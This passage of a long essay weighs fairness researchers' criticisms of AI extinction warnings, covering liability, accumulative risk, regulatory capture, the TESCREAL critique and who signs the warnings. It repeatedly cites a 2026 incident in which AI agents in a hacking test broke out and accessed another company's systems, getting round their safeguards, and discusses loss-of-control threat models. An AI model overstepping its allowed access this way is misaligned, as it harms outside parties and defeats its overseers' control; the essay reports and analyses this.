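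Raji and her co-authors are still right about reliability. The Lean proof checker rejects any faulty step, so Claude could make many mistakes and still arrive at a correct proof, but most work has no such checker. Gebru told The Paper that the false military report about the merchant ship was a perfect example of a stochastic parrot.

An officer who has to decide whether to believe an AI's report needs to know how often the AI is wrong. For loss of control, what a system can do at its best matters more, because an agent that fails at nine break-ins out of ten has still broken in once. The fear of badly chosen goals depends only on systems being good at pursuing something, whether or not it is what their developers asked for. It does not depend on the industry being able to make AI carry out any clearly stated objective, although Raji and her co-authors thought it did.

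### From a break-in to extinction

The events of 2026 were still far from ending humanity. To do that, a system would have to keep operating after people had noticed it and tried to stop it. It would also need a reason to act against human survival and a means of killing billions of people or permanently disempowering them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how a test worked. METR's findings support the step in Hinton's argument from a narrow task to unauthorized access, but not the further step from access to lasting control. The Riemann proof is evidence of a system's ability, but not of what the system would try to do with it.

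Both events should make a catastrophe seem more likely than it did in 2023, but nobody can say by how much. Gebru points out that forecasters in this field have a bad record. She reminded The Paper that Hinton once predicted radiologists would be obsolete within five years, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had expected a much older technique, the hidden Markov model, to lead to the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone's dates. But the skeptics have misjudged the pace too. Several hundred agents attacked an outside company only four years after Raji's judgment of "extremely premature".

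Gebru also objects to having to prove a negative. She told Duran that when journalists ask how she knows there are no machine gods, she answers that she is not the person they should be asking. In science, whoever makes a claim normally has to support it. Safety rules often put the burden of proof on a product's maker instead, and fairness researchers generally want more rules of this kind. Raji and her co-authors cite the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on AI in medical devices, which do not take a product's performance for granted. If a company has to show that its product works before selling it, it should also have to show that it can keep the product under control.

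How much evidence lawmakers need depends on the measure. Checking that a test environment is isolated is inexpensive and would be worthwhile even if extinction were impossible. The world could lose a great deal from a ban on superintelligence if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so a ban needs a stronger case. The break-in is enough to justify the inspections, but it doesn't settle the argument about a ban.

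### The bridge and its builder

In September 2026 Gebru argued that when a bridge collapses, people question whoever built it, not the bridge. In her view, saying that a model "escaped" is like blaming the bridge. She worries about where this will lead, and asked in her interview with The Paper whether a company would blame its chatbot for saying something dangerous to a child.

Salvaggio (2026) shares this worry in *The System From Nowhere*, criticizing descriptions of AI as a force that arose by itself, which leave out the people who deliberately designed it.

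Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that in June a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The judges rejected the defense that users could check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier explains that the law has traditionally distinguished between a phone company, which carries whatever its customers say, and a newspaper, which chooses its words and is responsible for them, and the German court in effect treated Google like a newspaper.

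Raji and her co-authors had recommended this approach in 2022. They wrote that once people see a harmful AI system as a product that does not work, "regulatory authority is easy to find". In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone. Buyers can rely on warranties, and people injured by a defective product can sue its maker even if they did not buy it. But as of 2022, defective software had never led to an American product-liability verdict, partly because no court had clearly ruled that software is a product.

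Their catalog of failures includes products with missing safety features, such as a smoke detector that its owner could accidentally switch off with a wave of the hand. A hacking test from which agents can reach another company belongs in the same category, so even someone who thinks the break-in was a warning of something worse can also treat it as a product failure.

More capable systems make this argument stronger. AI companies have publicly warned that their systems might escape control, so they can hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If courts accept that reasoning, every public warning by an executive could become evidence against the company, regardless of its lobbying.

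But Gebru's comparison is no argument against the danger itself, since a bridge collapse is just as deadly when the builder was negligent. Investigators examine the wreckage as well as the builder to learn why the bridge fell and whether others will. Unlike a bridge, AI agents can also look for ways around their safeguards, and the agents in July found one.

Liability also works mostly after the fact. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to sue. Anyone who takes loss of control seriously will therefore want systems inspected before they go into use, as bridges are before they open.

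### How ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, cites this as an example of how people usually separate existential risks from social ones. She thinks this separation overlooks a way one could lead to the other.

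Most of the warnings concern what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Accumulative risk instead builds up through smaller disruptions. Each one leaves society less able to cope with the next, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does.

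She illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040 where deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into people's household devices, and networks of hijacked machines attack power grids. Mass surveillance is almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems can feed one another without a superintelligence seizing power. If citizens resist surveillance, for instance, a government may respond with more of it, which weakens democracy further.

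Bales (2025) makes a related case in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that many governments and companies continue to share power, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Even then, he argues, AI could cause several separate harms that interact to produce a catastrophe. The interaction matters most because the harms together would do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. If disinformation and mass unemployment occurred together, for example, a government that nobody believes might be unable to organize help for people out of work. Bales does not predict that this will happen, and he compares his work to NASA's studies of how a space mission might fail.

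His assumption that agents would not use "radically unexpected strategies in pursuit of seemingly innocuous goals" already looks less safe, because breaking into another company to learn how a test works comes close to that. His argument still holds, but the sudden danger may come with the gradual one.

The accumulative view addresses part of Haven's objection because it starts from harms that researchers have already documented. It also fits her description of doomsday as one possibility on a spectrum of risks. And it gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about fraud, surveillance and unfair decisions, which they might otherwise leave to others.

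Its last step, however, is as speculative as anything in the warnings. Societies have come through wars, depressions and long periods of official lying. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but does not try to locate the point of no return. Without a rough idea of where it lies, a pessimist could count almost any bad news as a step toward collapse, and Haven's complaint about unfalsifiable threats would apply again.

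Fairness researchers might also hesitate to defend their work on these terms. If police arrest a man because of a false face match, he suffers an injustice whether or not it contributes to the collapse of civilization. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, so a government that ranked harms by their contribution to a collapse could neglect some of the harms fairness researchers care about most.

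Sudden and gradual risks also call for different precautions. Secure test environments and a reliable way to shut systems down would help against a sudden loss of control but do little about propaganda or unemployment. To prevent a gradual collapse, governments would have to track how harms in the economy, politics and security affect one another, which is difficult when a different agency is responsible for each.

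## Whether the warnings serve the companies that build AI

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the public that their own technology might endanger humanity. Few companies say this about their products, so critics have looked for a hidden motive. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) complained that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei sound like "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger which someone else should prevent". He advised readers to treat such talk as misdirection.

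Critics who say the warnings serve the companies can mean different things. Some say the warnings advertise AI by making it sound powerful. Others think fear of AI leads to rules that big companies can shape or easily survive. A third group thinks the executives sincerely hold an ideology in which they are the ones to save humanity.

Gebru combines all of these claims. She told Duran in November 2026 that the warnings carry a coded message that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine, and that there will be an apocalypse if they don't. But the claims are hard to reconcile, because an executive who invents a danger to raise the share price does not believe in it, as a true believer would. Evidence that executives are sincere therefore weakens the charge of marketing and strengthens the charge of ideology.

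### Whether fear sells AI

The commercial argument is that customers and investors will take danger as a sign of power. The blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks this is false, summarizes it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) as the claim that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough to do an office task. Gebru attributes the timing of the warnings to OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public and wanting defense contracts.

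Grand language about AI appeals to at least one very large customer, the US government. On September 29, President Trump told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gebru criticizes this vocabulary. But Trump spent that day praising the industry, and nothing suggests that he took the phrase from warnings about extinction.

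A company can also make its products sound powerful without making them sound deadly. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026) describes how AI companies use famous unsolved problems in mathematics to show off their systems. Ringer supports a protest against this practice by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and argues that the companies' rushed announcements hold the subject back. Solving a famous problem advertises a product better than predicting disaster does, and it frightens far fewer people.

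Fear of AI hurts the companies, which need permission to build data centers and have little to gain from worried voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI down. Barrett attended a meeting in New Jersey where his neighbors questioned their congresswoman about data centers and about self-improving machines taking over the world.

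Gebru's point about timing is also hard to test. She told Duran that the companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" with their share sales in mind, and then that they were using it "as an excuse not to IPO", meaning not to sell shares after all. Each could be true at a different moment. But if her theory can explain both a sale and the lack of one, nothing the companies do with their shares can count against it. A fairer test would be whether executives stop issuing warnings once the warnings start to drive customers away.

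Alexander's best evidence against the marketing claim is a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed strategy for dealing with superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and by Alexander's account Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had no AI product to advertise.

This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence about how often he voices the fear now, or in what words, since a company can choose the most useful moment to say something its chief executive has believed for years. It also applies only to Amodei, and Altman's motives may be different.

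Even so, a company may gain more subtly by presenting itself as the careful one in a dangerous business. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, worries that work on safety can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety". For example, a model might pass every test of whether it helps with weapons, although its maker underpaid the people who labeled its training data. This version of the marketing claim seems the most plausible because it does not require anyone to lie about the danger. Readers can check it by comparing what a company promises with what it does.

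### How warnings could lead to friendly rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this in AI: the technology changes fast, the companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

In Stigler's classic version of regulatory capture, big companies welcome strict rules, such as expensive licenses, because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Conservatives often accuse AI companies of this. *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026) reports that Hemingway, a conservative journalist, believes the companies want to "keep anybody else out for decades to come" and to control speech after Trump leaves office. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also calls Anthropic's warnings an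 attempt at regulatory capture.

Gebru uses the same term for nearly the opposite, the self-policing she called a "ploy" in her interview with Goodman. She fears the rules will be too weak, whereas Hemingway fears they will be strong enough to shut out competitors, so evidence for one fear does not support the other.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center, explains in *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* how a warning might produce weak rules. She points out that when OpenAI asks for regulation, it asks for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which would exclude everything the company already sells. A lawmaker who passed such rules might feel that the job was done. Anyone can check this argument by looking at which of a company's current products its proposal would cover.

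### The White House accord

Gebru's strongest recent example is the White House agreement of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signers were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and the president.

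The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to judge whether they work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They also said they would work to keep their systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, two months after OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face.

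The accord names no auditors and has no legal force, as *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Zuckerberg said the industry's leaders had drafted the principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

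The companies wrote their own rules, and nobody can punish them for breaking the rules. Gebru is right to call this self-regulation, but it is less clear that warnings about extinction caused it. The government was under pressure because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and voters disliked data centers, with elections five weeks away. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed, though neither had signed the extinction statement, so companies seem happy to regulate themselves whether or not they predict a catastrophe.

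The accord made things worse if its voluntary promises replaced binding rules that Congress was about to pass. But Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, in which case even a weak promise of audits might be a small improvement.

According to the text, it also "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Codifying them could turn a promise into an obligation. It could also let the companies decide the law's content in advance, since they wrote the steps.

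### What the companies lobby for

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied what AI companies want from lawmakers. In January and February 2024, they interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues defined regulatory capture strictly, as a policy that results from the industry's influence and harms the public interest. They did not count influence alone as capture, because regulators need to learn from people who know the technology.

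Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak rules or none, which is closer to Gebru's worry than to Hemingway's. The idea that companies might use rules against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that AI companies had no market to defend because their products had yet to succeed commercially. That reason no longer holds. The other said that when training a model costs a billion dollars, the price alone keeps rivals out.

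A former congressional staff member said that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This motive will be important to watch for if Congress ever turns the White House accord into law.

The experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions lawmakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method. Warnings about extinction could work this way, but most of the experts' examples were of companies arguing that regulation would slow innovation or let China win. One expert said that executives who oppose rules like to promote "the builders", engineers who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. These interviews suggest that companies more often tried to avoid regulation by playing down the danger of AI than by warning about it.

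Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Seventeen interviews are too few to settle the question, and they took place more than two years before the warnings of 2026.

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. Industry hired 85% of them. The count doesn't show what they lobbied for, but according to one congressional staff member, trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

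While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, companies tried to widen an exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. They also tried to raise the amount of computing power at which a model would count as advanced, so that fewer would face the stricter rules. Cédric O, a former French official known for criticizing the technology industry, lobbied for an exemption that would have helped Mistral, a French AI company in which he had a stake.

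In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, the danger the companies had warned about. OpenAI had opposed the bill, although Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta objected as well. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's opposition fits West's suspicion that companies support regulation in general but resist particular bills that would bind them. It fits less well with the theory that the warnings were a scheme to obtain strict rules, because OpenAI should then have welcomed the bill.

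### A count of the industry's arguments

Fairness researchers have produced some of the best evidence on how companies talk about regulation, and it does not support the idea that companies mainly talk about extinction. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference, Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles and found 249 attempts by companies or governments to weaken oversight of AI. In 49 of the articles they also found arguments justifying such attempts, which they sorted into 11 kinds.

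The most common argument, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were also frequent. None of the 11 kinds of argument concerns human extinction.

This isn't conclusive. Birhane and colleagues have a separate category for "hyping technologies", which might include some talk of superintelligence. They took 75 of their 100 articles from Reuters, and the latest Reuters article is from March 2025. The labels also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and at first they agreed completely on only 21, then settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also count breaking copyright or privacy law as a form of capture, which Wei's stricter definition would leave out.

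Still, one of the three periods Birhane and colleagues studied included the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where extreme risks dominated the agenda. If companies relied on fear of extinction to get the rules they wanted, the study should have found signs of it in that period. Birhane and colleagues also mention the tens of millions of dollars that Brockman, Zuckerberg and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have pledged to promote "industry-friendly policies". Most of the industry's political spending seems to be aimed at getting fewer rules.

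A company can also benefit from accusing others of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate figures who make this accusation, because a company that wants no regulation can attack any proposal by claiming that a rival is behind it. This concern doesn't apply to Gebru, who wants companies held to the law, but it is a reason to ask what an accuser wants instead.

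Amodei's call for a general slowdown is harder to interpret. A slowdown would cost every developer money, but it would also help whichever company was ahead when it began. Terms that let competitors catch up would be better evidence of good faith than a call to slow down.

### TESCREAL

The ideological claim assumes that the executives mean what they say. Gebru developed the claim with the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements.

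| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | A branch of transhumanism, prominent in the 1990s, that expected open-ended progress and much longer lives |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will surpass human intelligence, and people should help this happen well |
| Cosmism | Human and artificial minds should spread through the universe |
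| Rationalism | An online community that tries to reason better, and that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays |
| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do |

Gebru and Torres base their argument on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a biologist who later became president of the British Eugenics Society, popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Transhumanists of the 1990s hoped to improve people with new technology, and several of the later movements grew out of their circles. Gebru and Torres think these movements kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence and their hope of creating a superior being, which the movements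 now expect to be a machine.

On this account, people who promise utopia and people who fear extinction both regard artificial general intelligence as the most important event in history, and both conclude that the right people must build or control it. Gebru told Duran that the billionaires Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn had put money into AI and had talked about its danger ever since they got involved.

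Gebru and Torres also give a practical reason, which doesn't depend on the history, to prefer systems built for specific tasks. Engineers test a product against its purpose, and a system that is supposed to do everything has no definite purpose. Gebru still prefers task-specific systems.

The movements have influenced the field. In an essay also titled *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot traces today's promises of escape from the body and from death to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. According to the online magazine Arc, Yudkowsky declared in 1998, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." Two years later he founded an institute that he hoped would bring the Singularity about. The 2013 debate is good evidence that Amodei was sincere, but it also supports Gebru and Torres, because it places the future head of Anthropic among the people they describe.

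But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Eugenicists also founded much of modern statistics, which fairness researchers use to measure discrimination. If a safety researcher ranks human lives by intelligence, that is a reason to reject the ranking, but it doesn't affect whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off.

The label also covers people who want opposite things, so you can't infer from it whether someone wants AI built faster or stopped. Yudkowsky came to believe that AI could wipe out humanity and became one of the best-known opponents of building it, while Kurzweil still looks forward to it. The label also includes effective altruists, many of whom work on malaria or farm animals and have no particular hopes for AI.

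The ideological claim would be weaker if people with no connection to these movements were just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The survey came from AI Impacts, a group with roots in the rationalist community, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Ideas can also spread beyond the movement that started them. Even so, it's hard to believe that more than half of these researchers are transhumanists.

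### Warnings from people with little to gain

The most direct reply to all three claims is that many of the people giving the warnings don't run AI companies. Alexander's main examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though this became true of Hinton only when he left Google in 2023. Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If business interests explained who was afraid, we would expect the warnings to come from LeCun rather than from Hinton and Bengio, though three people are a tiny sample.

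Some people gave up or risked money to be able to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares in 2026. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit, and later put the chance of disaster soon after human-level AI at 50%. A cynic could answer that a famous dissenter gains attention and may find work at an organization funded by safety donors, but most people would not consider that a good trade for millions of dollars.

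These sacrifices show that people outside the companies share the fear. They don't show that the executives are sincere, since the executives have kept their jobs and their shares. The companies also have more than one motive. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017 to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. He remembers that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. If his memory is right, at least one senior person at OpenAI saw the safety plan as a distraction from business rather than as useful marketing.

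Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He is right about the crudest of them, in which executives made up the danger, but he dismisses the others too quickly. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer rules that don't restrict its current products, and OpenAI's record on the California bill looks a lot like that.

A warning can be true even if the company that issues it benefits from it. A company's motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, whether it calls its product dangerous or safe. Someone who distrusts everything OpenAI and Anthropic publish therefore has no grounds for assuming that their systems are under control, and has more reason than most people to want inspectors whom the companies neither choose nor pay.

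## The charge that a narrow group speaks for everyone

Fairness researchers have complained for ten years that the people who warn about AI are too much alike: rich, male, Western and close to the companies that build it. Such people can sincerely fear a catastrophe and gain nothing by saying so, yet still see the world from an unusual position. The complaint includes three claims. The first is that most of the famous warnings seem to come from a small, privileged group. The second is that people in this group may fear what could happen to themselves and overlook what is already happening to others. The third is that the same sort of people may end up choosing which systems get built and how governments respond.

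### From Crawford's essay to Gebru's interviews

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft who studies the social effects of technology, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in The New York Times. She wrote that Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars with warnings about superintelligent machines, while ordinary software might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she described the loudest voices in the debate as "affluent white men" and wrote that for them the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator". She wrote that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

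The description fitted the two men she named. Her explanation of why they were afraid was a guess, as she acknowledged with the word "perhaps".

West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, turned from the people who warn about AI to the people who build it. They described a "discrimination feedback loop", in which an unrepresentative workforce and discriminatory products reinforce each other. Sarah Myers West returned to the subject when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. By then she was managing director of the AI Now Institute, and she wanted people to ask "whose needs are being put front and center", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*

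Some of the best-known versions of the charge therefore come from one small circle of colleagues. Meredith Whittaker also worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft when they wrote their 2019 report. That doesn't make them wrong, but it would count against them if a claim's truth depended on how many people made it and who paid them.

Timnit Gebru was still making the charge in November 2026, when she told Duran that every few years "these men, and it's usually all men, write a letter", citing the letters of 2015 and 2023. That August, in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she had applied the same criticism to AI training data, saying that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

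### Who signed the extinction statement

The extinction statement of May 2023 is a good test of the charge that a narrow group speaks for everyone, because it contains no argument and relies entirely on the standing of its signers. The organizers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists its signers with their jobs. The table below counts signers from the top of the list as it stood in January 2026, and the order may have been different in 2023. Each signer counts toward the country where their employer is based.

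| Names counted | Companies that build AI | Universities and research institutes | Others | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | US 2, Canada 2, Britain 1 |
| First 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | US 6, Canada 2, Britain 1, China 1 |
| First 20 | 7 | 9 | 4 | US 10, China 5, Britain 2, Canada 2, Russia 1 |
| First 50 | 20 | 22 | 8 | US 31, Britain 7, China 5, Canada 3, and one each for Austria, France, Russia and Taiwan |

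How narrow the group of signers looks depends on which names one reads. The first five include three heads of AI companies and nobody from outside North America and Britain. Among the first twenty, academics outnumber company employees and a quarter of the signers work in China. The fifteenth to nineteenth signers are four people who work in China and one who works in Russia.

The categories also depend on judgment. Hinton counts as an academic, though he had left Google that month. Bill Gates counts under "others", though he co-founded Microsoft. Counting both men under companies would give companies nine of the first twenty names and universities eight. James Manyika of Google counts as American, though he grew up in Zimbabwe.

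Headline writers also had to choose how to describe the signers. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) and AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) describe the same one-sentence statement and the same signers. Both headlines are accurate, but the first is more likely to make readers suspect a business motive.

Twenty people are less than 6% of the more than 350 who signed that May. They are also a poor sample, because the list is neither alphabetical nor random, and the organizers presumably put the people they most wanted readers to notice at the top.

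The list doesn't give anyone's race or income, so it is only a partial test of Crawford's phrase. But at least a dozen of the first fifty signers are women, including the Berkeley computer scientists Dawn Song and Anca Dragan. So Gebru's "usually all men" is wrong about this statement's signers, although she was talking about the people who write the letters.

Geography gives the charge better support. None of the first fifty signers works in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though the billions of people who live there would also die in a human extinction.

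### Whose harms the warnings count

In late 2023 the AI Now Institute complained that discussions of AI were often far removed from how people use it. It argued that AI's existing economic and physical harms fall disproportionately on society's most vulnerable people. *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026) made a similar contrast in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. It said that while leaders in technology and government debated a future threat to humanity, data centers were already an environmental threat to many Black and Brown communities in the United States.

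Extinction would kill the people in those communities too. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that if AI took over, "we're all in the same boat". A smaller catastrophe would probably hurt poor people most, since they have the least protection. Gebru mentioned billionaires' bunkers when she talked to Duran, and those would protect only their owners. So it is a mistake to treat loss of control as a danger only to the rich.

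Privilege may still affect which danger a person thinks about. A tenant whose landlord is using faulty software to evict her has a more urgent problem than superintelligence, and a famous professor probably doesn't. This could explain why prominent people talk more about the future, and also why they notice a distant danger that people in trouble have no time to consider, but it gives no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

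### Who decides

The claim about who decides is the strongest of the three, partly because people who fear extinction often agree with it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) warned that some of the world's richest men might be "deciding the fate of humanity right now". It cited men who didn't mind machines replacing people. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines through rewards, said "we should not resist succession".

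If Jacobin reports Page's view accurately, people worried about extinction and people worried about biased software both have good reason to want him to have less power over AI. Whittaker complained in 2023 that a handful of corporations would decide what AI does and whom it serves, and Coxon objected in 2026 to a private company deciding alone whether to stop improving its models.

The warnings have sometimes favored technology companies. When asked on CNN whether these companies would be part of the solution, Hinton answered that they were the people most likely to see how to keep AI under control. He may be right about their skill, since their engineers know the systems best, but that doesn't mean they should choose the goals or judge their own success. Gebru described AI research to Satyanarayana as "corporate-driven and sloppy", and anyone who agrees will want people outside the companies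 to have a say in both the goals and the judging.

The 2025 superintelligence statement partly met this objection by making "strong public buy-in" a condition for developing superintelligence. The earlier extinction statement did not address who should decide.

### How people received Gebru in 2020 and Hinton in 2023

Many fairness researchers think two departures from Google prove the charge about who speaks.

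| | Gebru, December 2020 | Hinton, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team | Turing Award winner, ten years at Google |
| Main warning | Biased, costly and unaccountable language models | AI that becomes smarter than people and takes control |
| When it came | Two years before ChatGPT | Five months after ChatGPT |
| Job | Google ended her employment in a dispute over her paper | He retired, then spoke |
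| Attitude to Google | Accused it of silencing her | Said it had "acted very responsibly" |
| Response | Protests by thousands of supporters, and harassment online | Worldwide coverage of the "godfather of AI" |

The press did cover Gebru's departure, but mostly as a dispute between a company and an employee, whereas it treated Hinton's as news about the future of humanity.

The day after Hinton's departure became public, Jake Tapper of CNN asked him whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Tapper took Gebru for a man, and Hinton corrected him. Hinton then said that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his own and that it was easier to speak up after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

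Hinton was right in the technical sense of "existential", because biased software is very unlikely to end humanity. But a company can treat an employee badly whether or not she is warning about extinction. Tapper had asked about supporting colleagues, and Hinton never said whether he wished he had done more.

Whittaker says Google pushed her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said she had seen no "solidarity or any action" from him when Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others were taking risks. She argued that senior people who stay quiet while a company punishes its critics are tacitly endorsing the punishment. Mitchell also said she was upset that Hinton had kept silent.

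Whittaker also found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms are existential, and imagined Hinton thinking, "Those aren't existential to me." Hinton uses the word to refer to the survival of humanity, while Whittaker is talking about whether a particular person can go on living a decent life.

Whittaker knew Hinton only slightly at Google, so she could report that he stayed away from rallies but not what he said in private. He did not answer Fast Company's request for comment. Her remark about his investments also proves little. She said he had put money into many AI startups, and O'Brien names one of them, Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the fearmongering about AI "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do, so an investor who wanted to help Cohere would be unlikely to spread Hinton's message.

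### Credit for the already famous

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. When two scientists make the same discovery, or write a paper together, their colleagues tend to credit whichever is already famous. The credit then brings money, students and attention, which make that scientist's next success more likely. Merton relied heavily on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had done with Nobel laureates, and he later admitted that she should have been his co-author.

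People of Color in Tech's *AI 'Godfather' Warns Of Better Form Of Intelligence As He Quits Google* (2023) makes a similar complaint about Hinton, and its headline adds that "Black Women Said It First". It names Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Yeshimabeit Milner of Data for Black Lives and Rediet Abebe of Harvard as people who had long called for regulation and fairness in AI.

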